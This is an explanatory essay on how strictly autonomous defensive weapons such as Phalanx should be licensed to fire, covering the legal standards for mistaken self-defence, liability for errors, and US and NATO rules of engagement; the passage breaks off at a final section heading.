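# How Strictly to License Autonomous Defensive Responses to Perceived Threats

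## What does it mean to license a machine to act in self-defence?

Some weapons and computer programs can respond to an attack without waiting for a person's approval. American warships have carried guns of this kind since 1980, and several armies fit smaller devices to their tanks. Because nobody decides at the moment of firing, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as an attack, how strong the evidence must be, and what the system may do in response. These conditions, set by law, policy or design, make up the system's licence. People disagree about how strict it should be. A narrow licence lets the system respond only to attacks its sensors can observe, or treats its owner as having acted wrongly whenever the threat turns out not to have been real. A broader one allows force based on an inference about what somebody is about to do, or accepts a sincere mistake as a justification.

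A ship's last-ditch gun is probably the plainest example of a machine licensed to act in self-defence. The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own radars and computer on a single mount. On 30 January 2024, the Phalanx on the American destroyer Gravely destroyed a cruise missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship in the Red Sea, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The missile came from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Destroyers carry missiles that reach much farther, and the official who confirmed the episode would not say why the gun was used instead. Such weapons are automated because the response has to come faster than a person can react, according to Kunstmann (2025) in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy.

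### How the gun works

The naval reference site NavWeaps describes the sequence in automatic mode. A search radar detects a contact about ten nautical miles away, and the software starts tracking it and compares the track with stored threat criteria. At about five miles, a second radar locks on. At about two miles, the gun opens fire, and the computer tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, correcting the aim until they meet. The gun stops firing when the target disappears from the radar or breaks up, and the mount moves on to the next target. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers the ten miles in about a minute and the last two in twelve seconds.

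To meet Phalanx's criteria, a contact must be getting closer, be able to hit the ship, and be moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum, which an operator can adjust. Phalanx does not read the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so that signal does not exempt a friendly jet that meets the criteria. Published descriptions differ on the second criterion. NavWeaps describes it as whether the contact could manoeuvre to hit the ship. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes it as whether the contact will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path. An aircraft passing just ahead of the bow could turn into the ship but will not hit it on its present course, so it meets the NavWeaps version but not the SIPRI one.

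In manual mode the computer handles every step before firing, including classifying the contact as a threat and displaying a recommendation to fire. An operator then fires the gun. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* also lists a semi-automatic mode, in which the gun needs approval before it fires. In standby it does nothing. In automatic mode the crew still watches and can break off the engagement. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run in automatic mode because they are the last line of defence.

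Twelve seconds leaves little time to notice an error, understand it and stop the gun. The question came up at a 2016 meeting of experts held by the International Committee of the Red Cross, in connection with C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx that protects military bases from rockets and mortar shells. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records one speaker's reply that C-RAM operated only for limited times. This is a reasonable point about when to switch the gun on, but it does not help much once the gun is running. The same presentation attributed the decision to attack to the commander who activates the system, which seems more accurate, because most of the human judgement is exercised earlier, when somebody accepts the settings and activates the system.

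Phalanx in automatic mode is an *autonomous weapon system*, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further decision by a person. The US Defense Department and the Red Cross use much the same definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and note that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, some of them decades old. They contrast it with a more demanding view, illustrated by an earlier British doctrine that required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament in 2023 that no universally agreed definition exists and that one is unlikely to emerge. The broad definition is more useful for licensing, because crude and sophisticated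 guns both need a rule about when to fire.

### What a licence can vary

The most contested setting is the trigger. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force already under way, such as a missile in flight. *Hostile intent* is a perceived threat of imminent force, inferred from behaviour before any attack, as when a fast boat turns towards the ship, speeds up and ignores the radio. Phalanx's trigger is close to a hostile act but not quite one, because its radar detects a fast object on a closing course rather than the launch itself. The designers chose to treat that pattern as an attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* calls such a pattern a "target profile" and notes that defensive weapons have mostly had fixed ones.

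A licence also sets how certain the machine must be of a threat before it fires, though often nobody writes this down as a number. In the Phalanx gun, the speed limits set it implicitly. If an operator lowers the minimum speed, the gun will engage slower missiles but also more aircraft, so the operator has accepted weaker evidence of a threat.

A licence also has to define what the system may protect. Trophy, an Israeli device that shields tanks from rockets, fires only if its computer calculates that the incoming munition would hit the vehicle. Iron Dome, which defends Israeli territory, calculates where a rocket will land and whether that place is worth defending with an interceptor. A broader licence might cover a neighbouring ship, a merchant convoy or a drone with nobody aboard. Even the Gravely's case may not have been strictly self-defence. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile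 Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) noted at the time that US Central Command had confirmed the shoot-down without specifying whether the missile was meant for the ship.

The permitted response can range from a warning, through evasion and disabling, to destruction. Some air defences and tank-protection systems jam or mislead an incoming missile's guidance, which SIPRI calls a soft kill, while others shoot the missile down. The maker of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, gave it a speech interface so that it could challenge people before firing. Trophy, a tank-protection system, can also calculate where the shooter is, according to SIPRI. That makes it possible to fire back at the person who launched a rocket, and a computer error would then have very different consequences from an error in destroying a rocket in flight. The same distinction applies in software,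 between blocking an intruder's connection and damaging the computer from which the intrusion seems to come.

Finally, a licence specifies a person's role. Engineers speak of a human *in the loop*, who must approve each shot, *on the loop*, who supervises and can abort, or *out of the loop*, with no supervision in real time. Some systems must react too quickly for a person to approve each shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a tank-protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while with a reaction time of half a millisecond, ten metres is enough. A sentry gun watching a fence has more time. One such gun, the Super aEgis II, could originally carry out the whole sequence alone, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The manufacturer said in 2017 that every user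 had set it to require a person's approval.

These settings interact, so it is hard to judge how strict a licence is from one setting alone. A system that may only sound a siren can safely have a very loose trigger. C-RAM's computer receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marks out zones in which it will fire. Limiting where it fires in this way partly makes up for the simplicity of its other criteria.

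### Judging a mistake

Suppose a warship is passing through a tense strait with its gun in manual mode. A small business jet, its radio and transponder dead, flies low and fast towards an airfield behind the ship. The officer at the console sees a closing track, gets no answer to two warnings, takes the jet for a missile and fires. Four people die, and there was never any attack. Was the shot justified?

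Under an *actual-facts standard*, defensive force is justified only if the threat really existed, whatever the defender believed. The officer's shot fails this test. Under a *reasonable-belief standard*, force is justified if the defender believed in the threat and a reasonable actor would have too. The officer probably passes, since most competent people with that screen and those few seconds would have reached the same conclusion. An *honest-belief standard* judges force against the threat the defender sincerely believed in, even if the belief was unreasonable, so the officer passes easily. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes these options for disputes between states as a purely objective, a mixed and a purely subjective test.

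If the console had instead shown the jet climbing, and the officer, certain that an attack was coming, had read it as a dive, the belief would still be sincere but no longer reasonable. The shot would then pass only the honest-belief standard. By SIPRI's account, the crew of the American warship Vincennes made a similar error in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner.

When the gun is in automatic mode and no officer decides whether to fire, the two standards that depend on belief cannot be applied directly, because the gun has no beliefs. Some person's belief has to stand in, and the obvious candidate is the commander who switched the gun on. It is fair to ask whether the commander could reasonably expect that in this strait, with this air traffic, anything meeting the criteria would be a missile. But the commander may have made that judgement hours before the jet appeared, and the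 designers who chose the criteria made theirs years before. An actual-facts standard does not depend on anyone's belief, which is a good part of its appeal for machines.

Awkwardly, it treats a careful shot and a reckless one alike if both hit a harmless jet, and it counts a shot fired because of a software error as justified if the shot happens to destroy a real missile. It also depends on investigators establishing the facts, which they may be unable to do if the evidence is at the bottom of the sea. A finding that a shot was unjustified does not settle whether anyone deserves punishment for it. A state might owe compensation for the jet even if everyone involved behaved well.

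### Two meanings of "objective"

People often use the word "objective" when arguing about licences, but they regularly mean different things by it. Some call a rule objective if it says a shot should be assessed afterwards by what was really there. Others mean that observable signs, such as speed, heading or a muzzle flash, trigger the rule, rather than somebody's judgement about an opponent's state of mind.

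The business jet separates the two. In automatic mode Phalanx would have fired on signs that any radar operator could confirm, so the trigger was as objective as anyone could ask. Judged by what was really there, the shot was wrong. The reverse combination is possible as well. A government could let its captains fire on a hunch about hostile intent and still accept that it is in the wrong every time the hunch proves false. So an argument for observable triggers does not support judging by actual facts, or the other way round, and a writer who calls for "an objective standard" without saying which has not yet said very much. (To make matters worse, lawyers also describe the reasonable-belief standard as objective, because it measures a person's belief against an outside yardstick.)

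### Why a machine can only act on evidence

Engineers cannot build the actual-facts standard into a weapon by instructing it to fire only when the threat is real, because its software can respond only to sensor data. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes autonomous weapons as applying force "based on sensor inputs". A sensor input is a radar echo or a patch of heat, from which the software computes a course and a speed. A live missile and an unarmed practice missile on the same course return much the same echo, so a program that works from the echo must treat them alike. The War Zone's article describes a video in which a Phalanx gun swings its barrels to follow an airliner passing overhead. The writer saw no real danger, and the gun did not fire, but it was responding only to sensor data about a large object in the sky.

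Newer Phalanx mounts have cameras for identifying a target before firing, and this extra evidence helps. But camera images, like civilian flight plans, are still only evidence and can be wrong or out of date. One speaker at the ICRC meeting pointed out that every autonomous weapon relies on a model of the environment it will work in, and becomes unpredictable outside it. People can therefore use the actual-facts standard to judge who was in the wrong after a shot, but a machine cannot use it to decide when to fire. The standard still affects that decision indirectly, because a navy that must answer for every mistake will probably demand stronger evidence before its guns fire.

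Any test based on evidence will sometimes be wrong. A *false alarm* is a harmless person or object treated as a threat, like the jet. A *miss* is a real threat treated as harmless; for a ship, this may mean being hit by a missile. With the same sensors, stricter criteria generally reduce false alarms but increase misses. The number of each also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all encounters that are real threats. If a ship's radar tracks 10,000 contacts in a month and two are missiles, the base rate is 0.02 per cent. A fast-approaching contact off Yemen in January 2024 was far more likely to be a missile than an identical contact off Florida, even if the gun's computer used the same criteria in both places.

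Several bodies of rules apply to a single shot. The *law on resort to force*, which comes from the UN Charter and from custom, governs when a state may use force against another. The two accepted grounds are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. The *law of armed conflict* governs how force may be used once fighting occurs. *Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders to its forces on when and how to use force, and they are often stricter than the law. Criminal law and human rights law cover police officers, householders and the traps people leave to guard property. Some governments also have policies specifically for autonomous weapons, as the United States does by directive. Whether a shot is lawful can depend on whether the states involved are already at war. A ship that shoots down another state's fighter in peacetime needs a claim of self-defence. Once the two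 states are at war, the fighter is a lawful target even if it wasn't attacking, and the main concern is mistaking an airliner for a fighter.

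## Between states, must the threat be real, or is a reasonable mistake enough?

In peacetime, a navy whose gun destroys another state's aircraft needs a claim of self-defence, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force between states. If the aircraft was harmless, the claim depends on whether a mistaken belief in an attack, or a machine's mistaken classification, can support it. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former State Department legal adviser, found only a few scholars who had examined mistaken self-defence by states, and almost nothing on the care a state owes when it hands the decision to a machine.

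### What the Charter and custom allow

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. In *Self-Defence*, Green reduces the law on this right to three main questions: whether the state suffered an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force; whether force was its last resort; and whether it used no more force than it needed to stop the attack. Lawyers call the last-resort requirement *necessity* and the limit on the amount of force *proportionality*. Both requirements come from custom, the rules that states create by acting consistently in the belief that the law requires it, and neither term appears in Article 51.

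The best-known statement of the custom comes from a dispute over the Caroline, a steamship that British-Canadian forces sank in American territory in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Many lawyers now use Webster's formula as the test for *anticipatory self-defence*, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. A crew with a missile twelve seconds away meets this test easily, unlike a government that has weeks to think.

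Scholars have long disputed whether the Charter allows any anticipatory self-defence. Several leading scholars read "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so that a state must wait for the attack before using force. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the subject, softens this reading by treating the attack as complete once somebody presses the button, so a state may shoot down a missile before it lands. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, thought it absurd to read any law as forcing a state to await a first strike that might decide the war. Deeks wrote in 2015 that the literal view seemed to be in the minority. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, still considers the legality of any force before an attack doubtful, mainly because nobody has defined "imminent" precisely.

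Some governments have claimed a much broader right. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 asserted a right to act against threats even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain. Few lawyers accept this. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed anticipatory self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*. Governments were less firm about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the strikes were illegal, but a mild or even supportive reaction from many states. Because customary law depends on what states do and tolerate, such reactions may eventually affect the law. Khachatryan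 (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, observes that few provisions of international law are so settled in principle yet so contested in application.

### May a machine exercise the right at all?

Kleczkowska sees no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. She argues that the machine makes no decisions in the legal sense, because its actions follow from the choices of the people who set its criteria and switched it on. She doubts that a supervisor watching the weapon in action can do much to correct an earlier bad decision. In her view, systems that intercept munitions in flight, such as Iron Dome and Trophy, are indisputably lawful because they respond to an attack already under way.

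That seems right when there really is a rocket. If the gun fires at an airliner instead, its defensive purpose does not settle whether the shot was lawful.

Kleczkowska is far more sceptical of machines that strike first. Their programmers would have to specify what an imminent attack looks like, which data would reveal it, when force has become the last resort, and how large a response is proportionate to an attack that has not happened. States have not agreed on these questions for human commanders. A weapon that has to handle every possible prelude to an attack would also be less predictable than one that reacts to a launch. She expects governments to let machines assess a threat but have a person authorise the strike.

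She has doubts even about the response to a real attack, because necessity and proportionality depend on conditions at the time, which designers cannot fully foresee. This is a small worry for a gun that shoots only at missiles, since destroying a missile in flight is hardly ever excessive, but a much bigger one for a system that fires back at the launcher, where there may be a crew or a town.

### The case for judging by the actual facts

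The Charter's text supports requiring a real attack. The right of self-defense exists "if an armed attack occurs", and where none occurred there was nothing to defend against. The drafters did not write "if a state reasonably believes that an armed attack is occurring", though they could have.

Two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, seem to support this reading. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports, the judges held that force in self-defence must be proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it. Leys infers that a shot cannot be necessary to respond to an attack that never happened. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case Iran brought over American attacks on its oil installations in the Persian Gulf, the court required the state claiming self-defence to prove that an armed attack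 had taken place. It also called the necessity requirement "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'".

These judgments are weaker authority than they look. Neither case was about a commander who had mistaken a harmless object for an attacker. In *Oil Platforms*, a real mine had badly damaged a warship, and the judges had to consider who was responsible and whether the American response was necessary and proportionate. By refusing the United States a "measure of discretion", they denied it the final say on what was necessary. A court can do that and still ask what a reasonable state would have believed, so "objective" in this passage could mean judging by the actual facts or only by a standard other than the state's own judgement. A similar remark in *Nicaragua*, that necessity is not purely a matter for a party's own judgement, concerns a treaty clause on essential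 security interests, not Article 51.

Green's case for objective criteria also leaves open whether a reasonable mistake is enough. He argues that outsiders can check afterwards whether there was an attack and what the response was like, and that a state's motives should make no difference. But motives are a separate issue from mistakes, since a state with good motives can still misread a radar screen.

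The general law of state responsibility gives firmer support to the view that the threat must be real. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* points out that mistake of fact is not among the circumstances that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed in 2001 as excusing a state from responsibility. The Toolkit gives the example of countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to a wrong. A state that retaliates against the wrong government for a cyber operation is responsible for a wrongful act, however careful its investigation. It would be odd to hold a state liable for that mistake but excuse it for sinking another country's ship by mistake.

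David Linnan's long 1991 study of the Vincennes case found little precedent or scholarly support for mistaken self-defence as a justification. The oldest example usually cited is from 1904, when Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats they took for Japanese torpedo boats. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) interprets the inquiry that followed as holding Russia absolutely liable, meaning regardless of fault. Leys, relying on Linnan, concludes that a state whose autonomous weapon fires by mistake in a crisis should expect to be held responsible.

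### The case for excusing a reasonable mistake

Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question extensively, tentatively takes the other side. He suggests that the law might excuse a mistake that was both honest and objectively reasonable, but only when a state reacts on the spot with no time to deliberate, as in Webster's formula. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar position in its commentary on Rule 71. It would judge a state's conclusion that an attack had occurred or was about to occur by the information available at the time, not by what came to light later.

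This view is attractive because a rule can guide a captain only through what the captain can know. If any competent officer would have fired, the next officer learns nothing useful from a finding that this one acted unlawfully. Supporters of the actual-facts standard can answer that the finding concerns the state, not the captain. Somebody has to bear the loss, and it is hard to see why it should be the people in the other aircraft.

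States had to take positions on this question in 1988, after the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in the mistaken belief that it was an attacking fighter. The United States called the firing a "lawful act of self-defense" and refused to concede legal liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*, published on the first anniversary. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice and noted in a written pleading that the United States was still defending the shooting as self-defense or as protection of its essential security interests. RMLNLU Law Review notes that the US Defense Department had concluded that the crew made an honest and reasonable mistake. According to Milanovic, Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil all seemed to accept that such a mistake might not make a state responsible.

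This is the best evidence that states accept an excuse for mistakes, but most of those governments were close American allies, and they were commenting on one emergency, not agreeing on a rule. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, condemned the use of force and took no position on whether the mistake had been honest or reasonable. The court never ruled, because Iran and the United States settled in 1996. According to Papp (2016), the court had by then never decided the merits of any case about an attack on an aircraft.

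The facts also fit the American argument rather badly. Although the ship's radars had recorded the airliner climbing, someone told the captain that it was descending to attack. His belief may have been reasonable given what he had heard, but the correct information was available on the ship. A state answers for its entire crew, so it is not obvious why the reasonableness of the captain's belief should settle the matter. The same difficulty arises when software misreads good sensor data and passes the error to an officer who has no reason to doubt it.

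Another case may yet produce a ruling. In May 2025 ICAO's governing council found that Russia had breached the international convention on civil aviation when a Russian missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. It was ICAO's first ruling of this kind, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September, arguing that the agency had erred in fact and law, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). But Russia is unlikely to plead a reasonable mistake, because it denies responsibility for the missile.

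### Does autonomy favour the actual facts?

Leys thinks that autonomous weapons should and probably will push the law towards an actual-facts standard. When a soldier shoots first, investigators can ask her whether she thought she saw an enemy taking aim, her gun went off by accident, or her orders were faulty. They cannot question a sophisticated learning system, and even its engineers may be unable to explain fully and intelligibly why it produced a given output. Leys would therefore have courts ask only whether a threat existed that met the Caroline test, regardless of the machine's reasoning.

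He expects this to make states more accountable, because fewer of them could escape responsibility by pointing to what they had perceived. He also expects better records, because a state that has to prove an attack will want its weapons to store everything their sensors detected. Some present designs would not preserve that evidence. One of his examples is Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. If a Harpy struck because a hostile radar had locked on to it, and no other Israeli unit had recorded the signal, the explosion would destroy the only evidence for Israel's claim.

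Leys makes a good point about records, but the argument from opacity is not enough to support Leys's conclusion. It does not apply to machines like the Phalanx gun, which fires according to a handful of criteria that an investigator can read. The actual facts can also be as hard to discover as a machine's reasons. When a machine fires at a missile in flight, the question is only whether the missile was there. But if an autonomous gunboat sinks a speedboat that was racing towards a tanker, whether there was a threat depends on what the speedboat would have done next, and nobody can now find that out. If the speedboat was also autonomous, its software may be as opaque as the gunboat's. The actual-facts standard is therefore much easier to apply to a hostile act than to hostile intent.

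The more serious objection is that one can ask whether the state behaved reasonably without examining the machine's reasons. Leys himself allows some inquiry into people's thinking when they used software to help them decide. Deeks in effect extends this to weapons that fire on their own, by asking about the people who built, tested and deployed them. Those people can testify, and they leave documents.

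### Deeks's underwater vehicles

Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way when it decides whether it is under attack, even if it delegates that decision to an autonomous system. A reasonable state would train the system on enough high-quality data and test it both during development and in realistic conditions, bearing in mind that it may meet other states' autonomous systems. It would also make sure the system used only necessary and proportionate force, and would conduct a thorough legal review of the weapon.

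She illustrates this with an imagined country, State A, that builds a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles. They stay at sea indefinitely and launch missiles at the source of any actual or imminent attack they perceive against State A. The military puts them through its standard tests. Two warships from State B then sail through State A's territorial sea in *innocent passage*, the right of foreign ships to cross coastal waters peacefully. The vehicles' software malfunctions and treats the passage as an imminent attack, and they sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, weak or misread tests, a system tuned to be too sensitive, or deployment in unsuitable waters, and the developers might never identify it.

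Strict liability is the actual-facts standard applied to a state. Under this standard, State A broke the law because there was no attack, and the quality of its testing is irrelevant.

Under an objective reasonableness standard, State A might not be to blame. It would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions so that the vehicles would fire only at truly imminent threats, and that the vehicles' error amounted to an honest and reasonable mistake about what the warships were doing. Deeks would put the burden of proof on State A. She adds that a reasonable state would deactivate the fleet after the accident and thoroughly retest it.

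Deeks is not content to leave it there, because the technology is new and a mistake could start a war. She would require further checks before deployment:

- very high confidence levels for the system's performance
- attempts by friendly hackers to break into it
- trials against an adversarial system, supplied by the state's own forces or an ally

She argues that an objectively reasonable state would do all this anyway. In case governments disagree, she proposes a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that would require it. She thinks State A would probably not meet that standard, because testing the system robustly, deliberately trying to make it fail and requiring very high confidence should have prevented the error.

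That last step is a little too easy. If the sinking itself shows that the tests were inadequate, the higher standard becomes strict liability. A state that did everything on the list must be able to meet the standard even if it was unlucky. Deeks recognises the need to know more about the testing, but governments publish very little about how confident they must be in a weapon before approving it, so an outside court would have no obvious benchmark.

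"Mistake" may also be the wrong word for what State A did. Suppose its tests had shown one false alarm in every 100,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 50,000 ships a year. State A should then expect to attack a harmless ship about once every two years. A captain does not plan to misread a screen, but a government that deploys this fleet has accepted roughly that many attacks in advance, without knowing which ships they will hit. Milanovic's excuse is also meant for people who have no time to deliberate. The vehicles may have had only seconds, but the officials who decided what would trigger them had years. This seems a good reason to make the excuse narrower for machines than for crews, and Deeks's extra checks are one way to do that.

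State A might instead plead *force majeure*, the excuse for irresistible or unforeseen events outside a state's control. But a state cannot use that excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or it had assumed the risk. Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that lawyers usually accept simple mechanical failures as force majeure but treat design flaws differently. If software works as built but mistakes a passing warship for an attacker, the error looks more like a design flaw.

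### How the law treats mistakes during a war

The law on mistakes of this kind is fuller once fighting has begun, because commanders make them often. The test in military manuals and tribunals is what a *reasonable commander* would have done with the information the real commander had, and it is meant to exclude what people learned afterwards. The two most important duties here are *distinction*, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets, and *precautions*, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking.

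A commander who skips the checks has broken the law even if the mistake was sincere. In *Iran Plane Downing Likely a Violation of International Humanitarian Law*, an article for Just Security, Evelyne Schmid reached that conclusion about the Ukrainian airliner Iran shot down in January 2020. According to Just Security, the officer who fired had tried for less than a minute to get guidance from his command centre.

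The harder case is the commander who does everything feasible and still kills civilians. Pacholska finds that scholars have paid this surprisingly little attention. Some think a state breaches the duty of distinction whenever it targets civilians, even by mistake, because the treaties state the duty without mentioning intent. Others think that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intention to hit them, so an honest and reasonable mistake is no breach. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it would not find a violation without evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent. She argues that the practice of paying victims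 without admitting liability supports neither view, because states pay in the same way for obvious violations.

Pacholska tests the rule on an invented case. A military base has a defensive gun that can fire at people as well as munitions. It detects anyone inside a set perimeter who is carrying a weapon and behaving in a hostile way, for example by ignoring warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack head towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to lights and loudspeakers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander approves the shot. Pacholska thinks this is no violation if no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the gun fires without separate confirmation. She finds that this breaches the rules on both precautions and distinction, because the state had not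 done everything feasible to verify the target.

So the same deaths are lawful or unlawful depending on whether somebody checked again. This rule is persuasive for a base with sentries and several minutes to spare, but it would be a poor one for a ship's gun with a few seconds left, where waiting for confirmation may let the missile hit. Whether a check is feasible depends heavily on time, and a state that automates a decision people had time to make gives up the check that might have excused its mistake.

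Leys foresees that a state might deny having used force at all, arguing that the machine acted outside anyone's control and that its conduct cannot be attributed to the state. On Pacholska's account, however, the commander who deployed the weapon is an organ of the state, and the decision to deploy it is enough to make the state responsible. She also considers machines that could rewrite their own rules of operation, though she stresses that none exist. For these, she suggests treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state, so that a blameless commander need not face a military court just to establish the state's responsibility.

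None of this is firmly settled. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list the legal status of unintended harm among the open disputes and think the unpredictability of autonomous weapons may make this dispute worse. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" In War*, argue that the law already makes states, not only individuals, responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

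### Compensation without blame

Yaël Ronen in 2009 and Rebecca Crootof in 2016 each proposed holding states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, which would make the reasonableness of a mistake irrelevant to liability. States have not adopted strict liability for these violations. Crootof's version is aimed at autonomous weapons. A war crime requires intention or recklessness, and a machine is capable of neither, so there may be nobody to convict when a machine commits an atrocity. She therefore proposes *war torts*, modeled on the civil law that makes a company pay for damage from a dangerous activity even if it was careful. The state would owe compensation but would not have to accept moral blame.

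Leys would extend the idea to autonomous weapons that fire in mistaken self-defence during a crisis. He thinks this could help prevent wars. Leaders often keep escalating because they fear looking weak at home, and treating the incident as an accident with a recognised remedy gives both sides a way to stop. Leaders already look for such ways out. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake.

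A scheme like this would make the choice between standards matter less. Even if State A's error was reasonable and therefore lawful, Deeks notes, it may still have to pay for the two warships, though lawyers disagree about this. The choice would still determine whether the sinking was illegal, which State B may care about more than the money. A wrongful sinking would entitle State B to demand reparation and take countermeasures until it gets it, whereas a lawful one would leave State B with two ships and their crews lost and no legal wrong to complain of. Under war torts, a rich state might also come to treat the payments as a running cost of keeping its weapons on a sensitive setting, especially if the payments were small. In the 1996 settlement over flight 655, the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting liability. Crootof proposes roughly the same arrangement,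 except that she would make the payment a legal obligation.

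## When do rules of engagement let soldiers fire at perceived hostile intent?

Soldiers and crews follow their rules of engagement when deciding whether to fire, while governments argue about the law on resort to force mostly afterward. In the American military, these rules derive from one document, the standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff last reissued in June 2005. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, each headquarters adapts them to its own mission, through as many as nine levels of command, and soldiers carry a short version on a pocket card.

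### The American definitions

The Department of Defense (2023) has released a partly redacted copy of the standing rules. They give every unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit and other American forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which is called *unit self-defence*. Soldiers also have a right of *individual self-defence*, but when they act as part of a unit, this right is part of the unit's, so their commander may restrict it.

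Under these rules, a hostile act includes force used directly to obstruct the mission. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force", or a threat of force to obstruct the mission. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts and circumstances known to American forces at the time, and people at any level may assess this. Force can be imminent without being "immediate or instantaneous".

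Because the assessment rests on what the troops knew, the rule depends more on what a soldier believed than on the actual facts. A soldier who shoots a man reaching for what turns out to be a phone has not broken the rule merely because there was no gun. The definition does not expressly require the soldier's conclusion to be reasonable.

The rules also limit how troops respond. If time permits, troops should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than they need, and only while the hostile act or intent continues. Troops need no sign of hostile intent to fire on a force that a senior authority has *declared hostile*.

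For ships, the drafters listed examples of conduct that might show hostile intent, but censors redacted nearly all of them. They left in the caution that precedes the list: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". This is sound advice for a captain but little help to anyone writing a program.

### Narrower rules in NATO

NATO's rules define "imminent" as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", which echoes Daniel Webster's letter about the Caroline. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, contrasts this with the American standing rules, which say that an imminent threat need not be "immediate or instantaneous". It notes that four earlier versions of the American rules lacked that sentence. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine Corps lawyer, attributes the change to the Bush administration's broader doctrine of national self-defence.

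Allies also disagree about whether acting on hostile intent is self-defence. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) notes that some nations use the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" for accomplishing the mission rather than for self-defence. France, Germany and Britain base a soldier's right to self-defence on domestic criminal law and limit it to an attack that is under way or about to happen. Their soldiers need separate authorisation to use force against a less direct threat.

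The British rules in Afghanistan show how this worked. Every soldier carried a card setting out the right of self-defence. Rule 421 separately allowed an attack on anyone demonstrating hostile intent that fell short of an imminent attack, and rule 422 covered hostile acts that fell short of an actual one, such as laying mines on a route that troops were likely to use. Units had to apply to headquarters for these powers until 1 May 2009, when the British commander in Helmand province made them standing rules. (NATO and most European guidance likewise counts laying a mine as a hostile act, whereas the American definition requires an attack or other use of force.)

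The classification matters because a commander can withdraw a power granted for a mission much more easily than a right of self-defence. From 2009, NATO commanders in Afghanistan restricted offensive force to reduce civilian deaths. These limits took away some of European soldiers' authority to act on ambiguous threats, while Americans largely kept theirs.

### How soldiers used the rules in Afghanistan and Iraq

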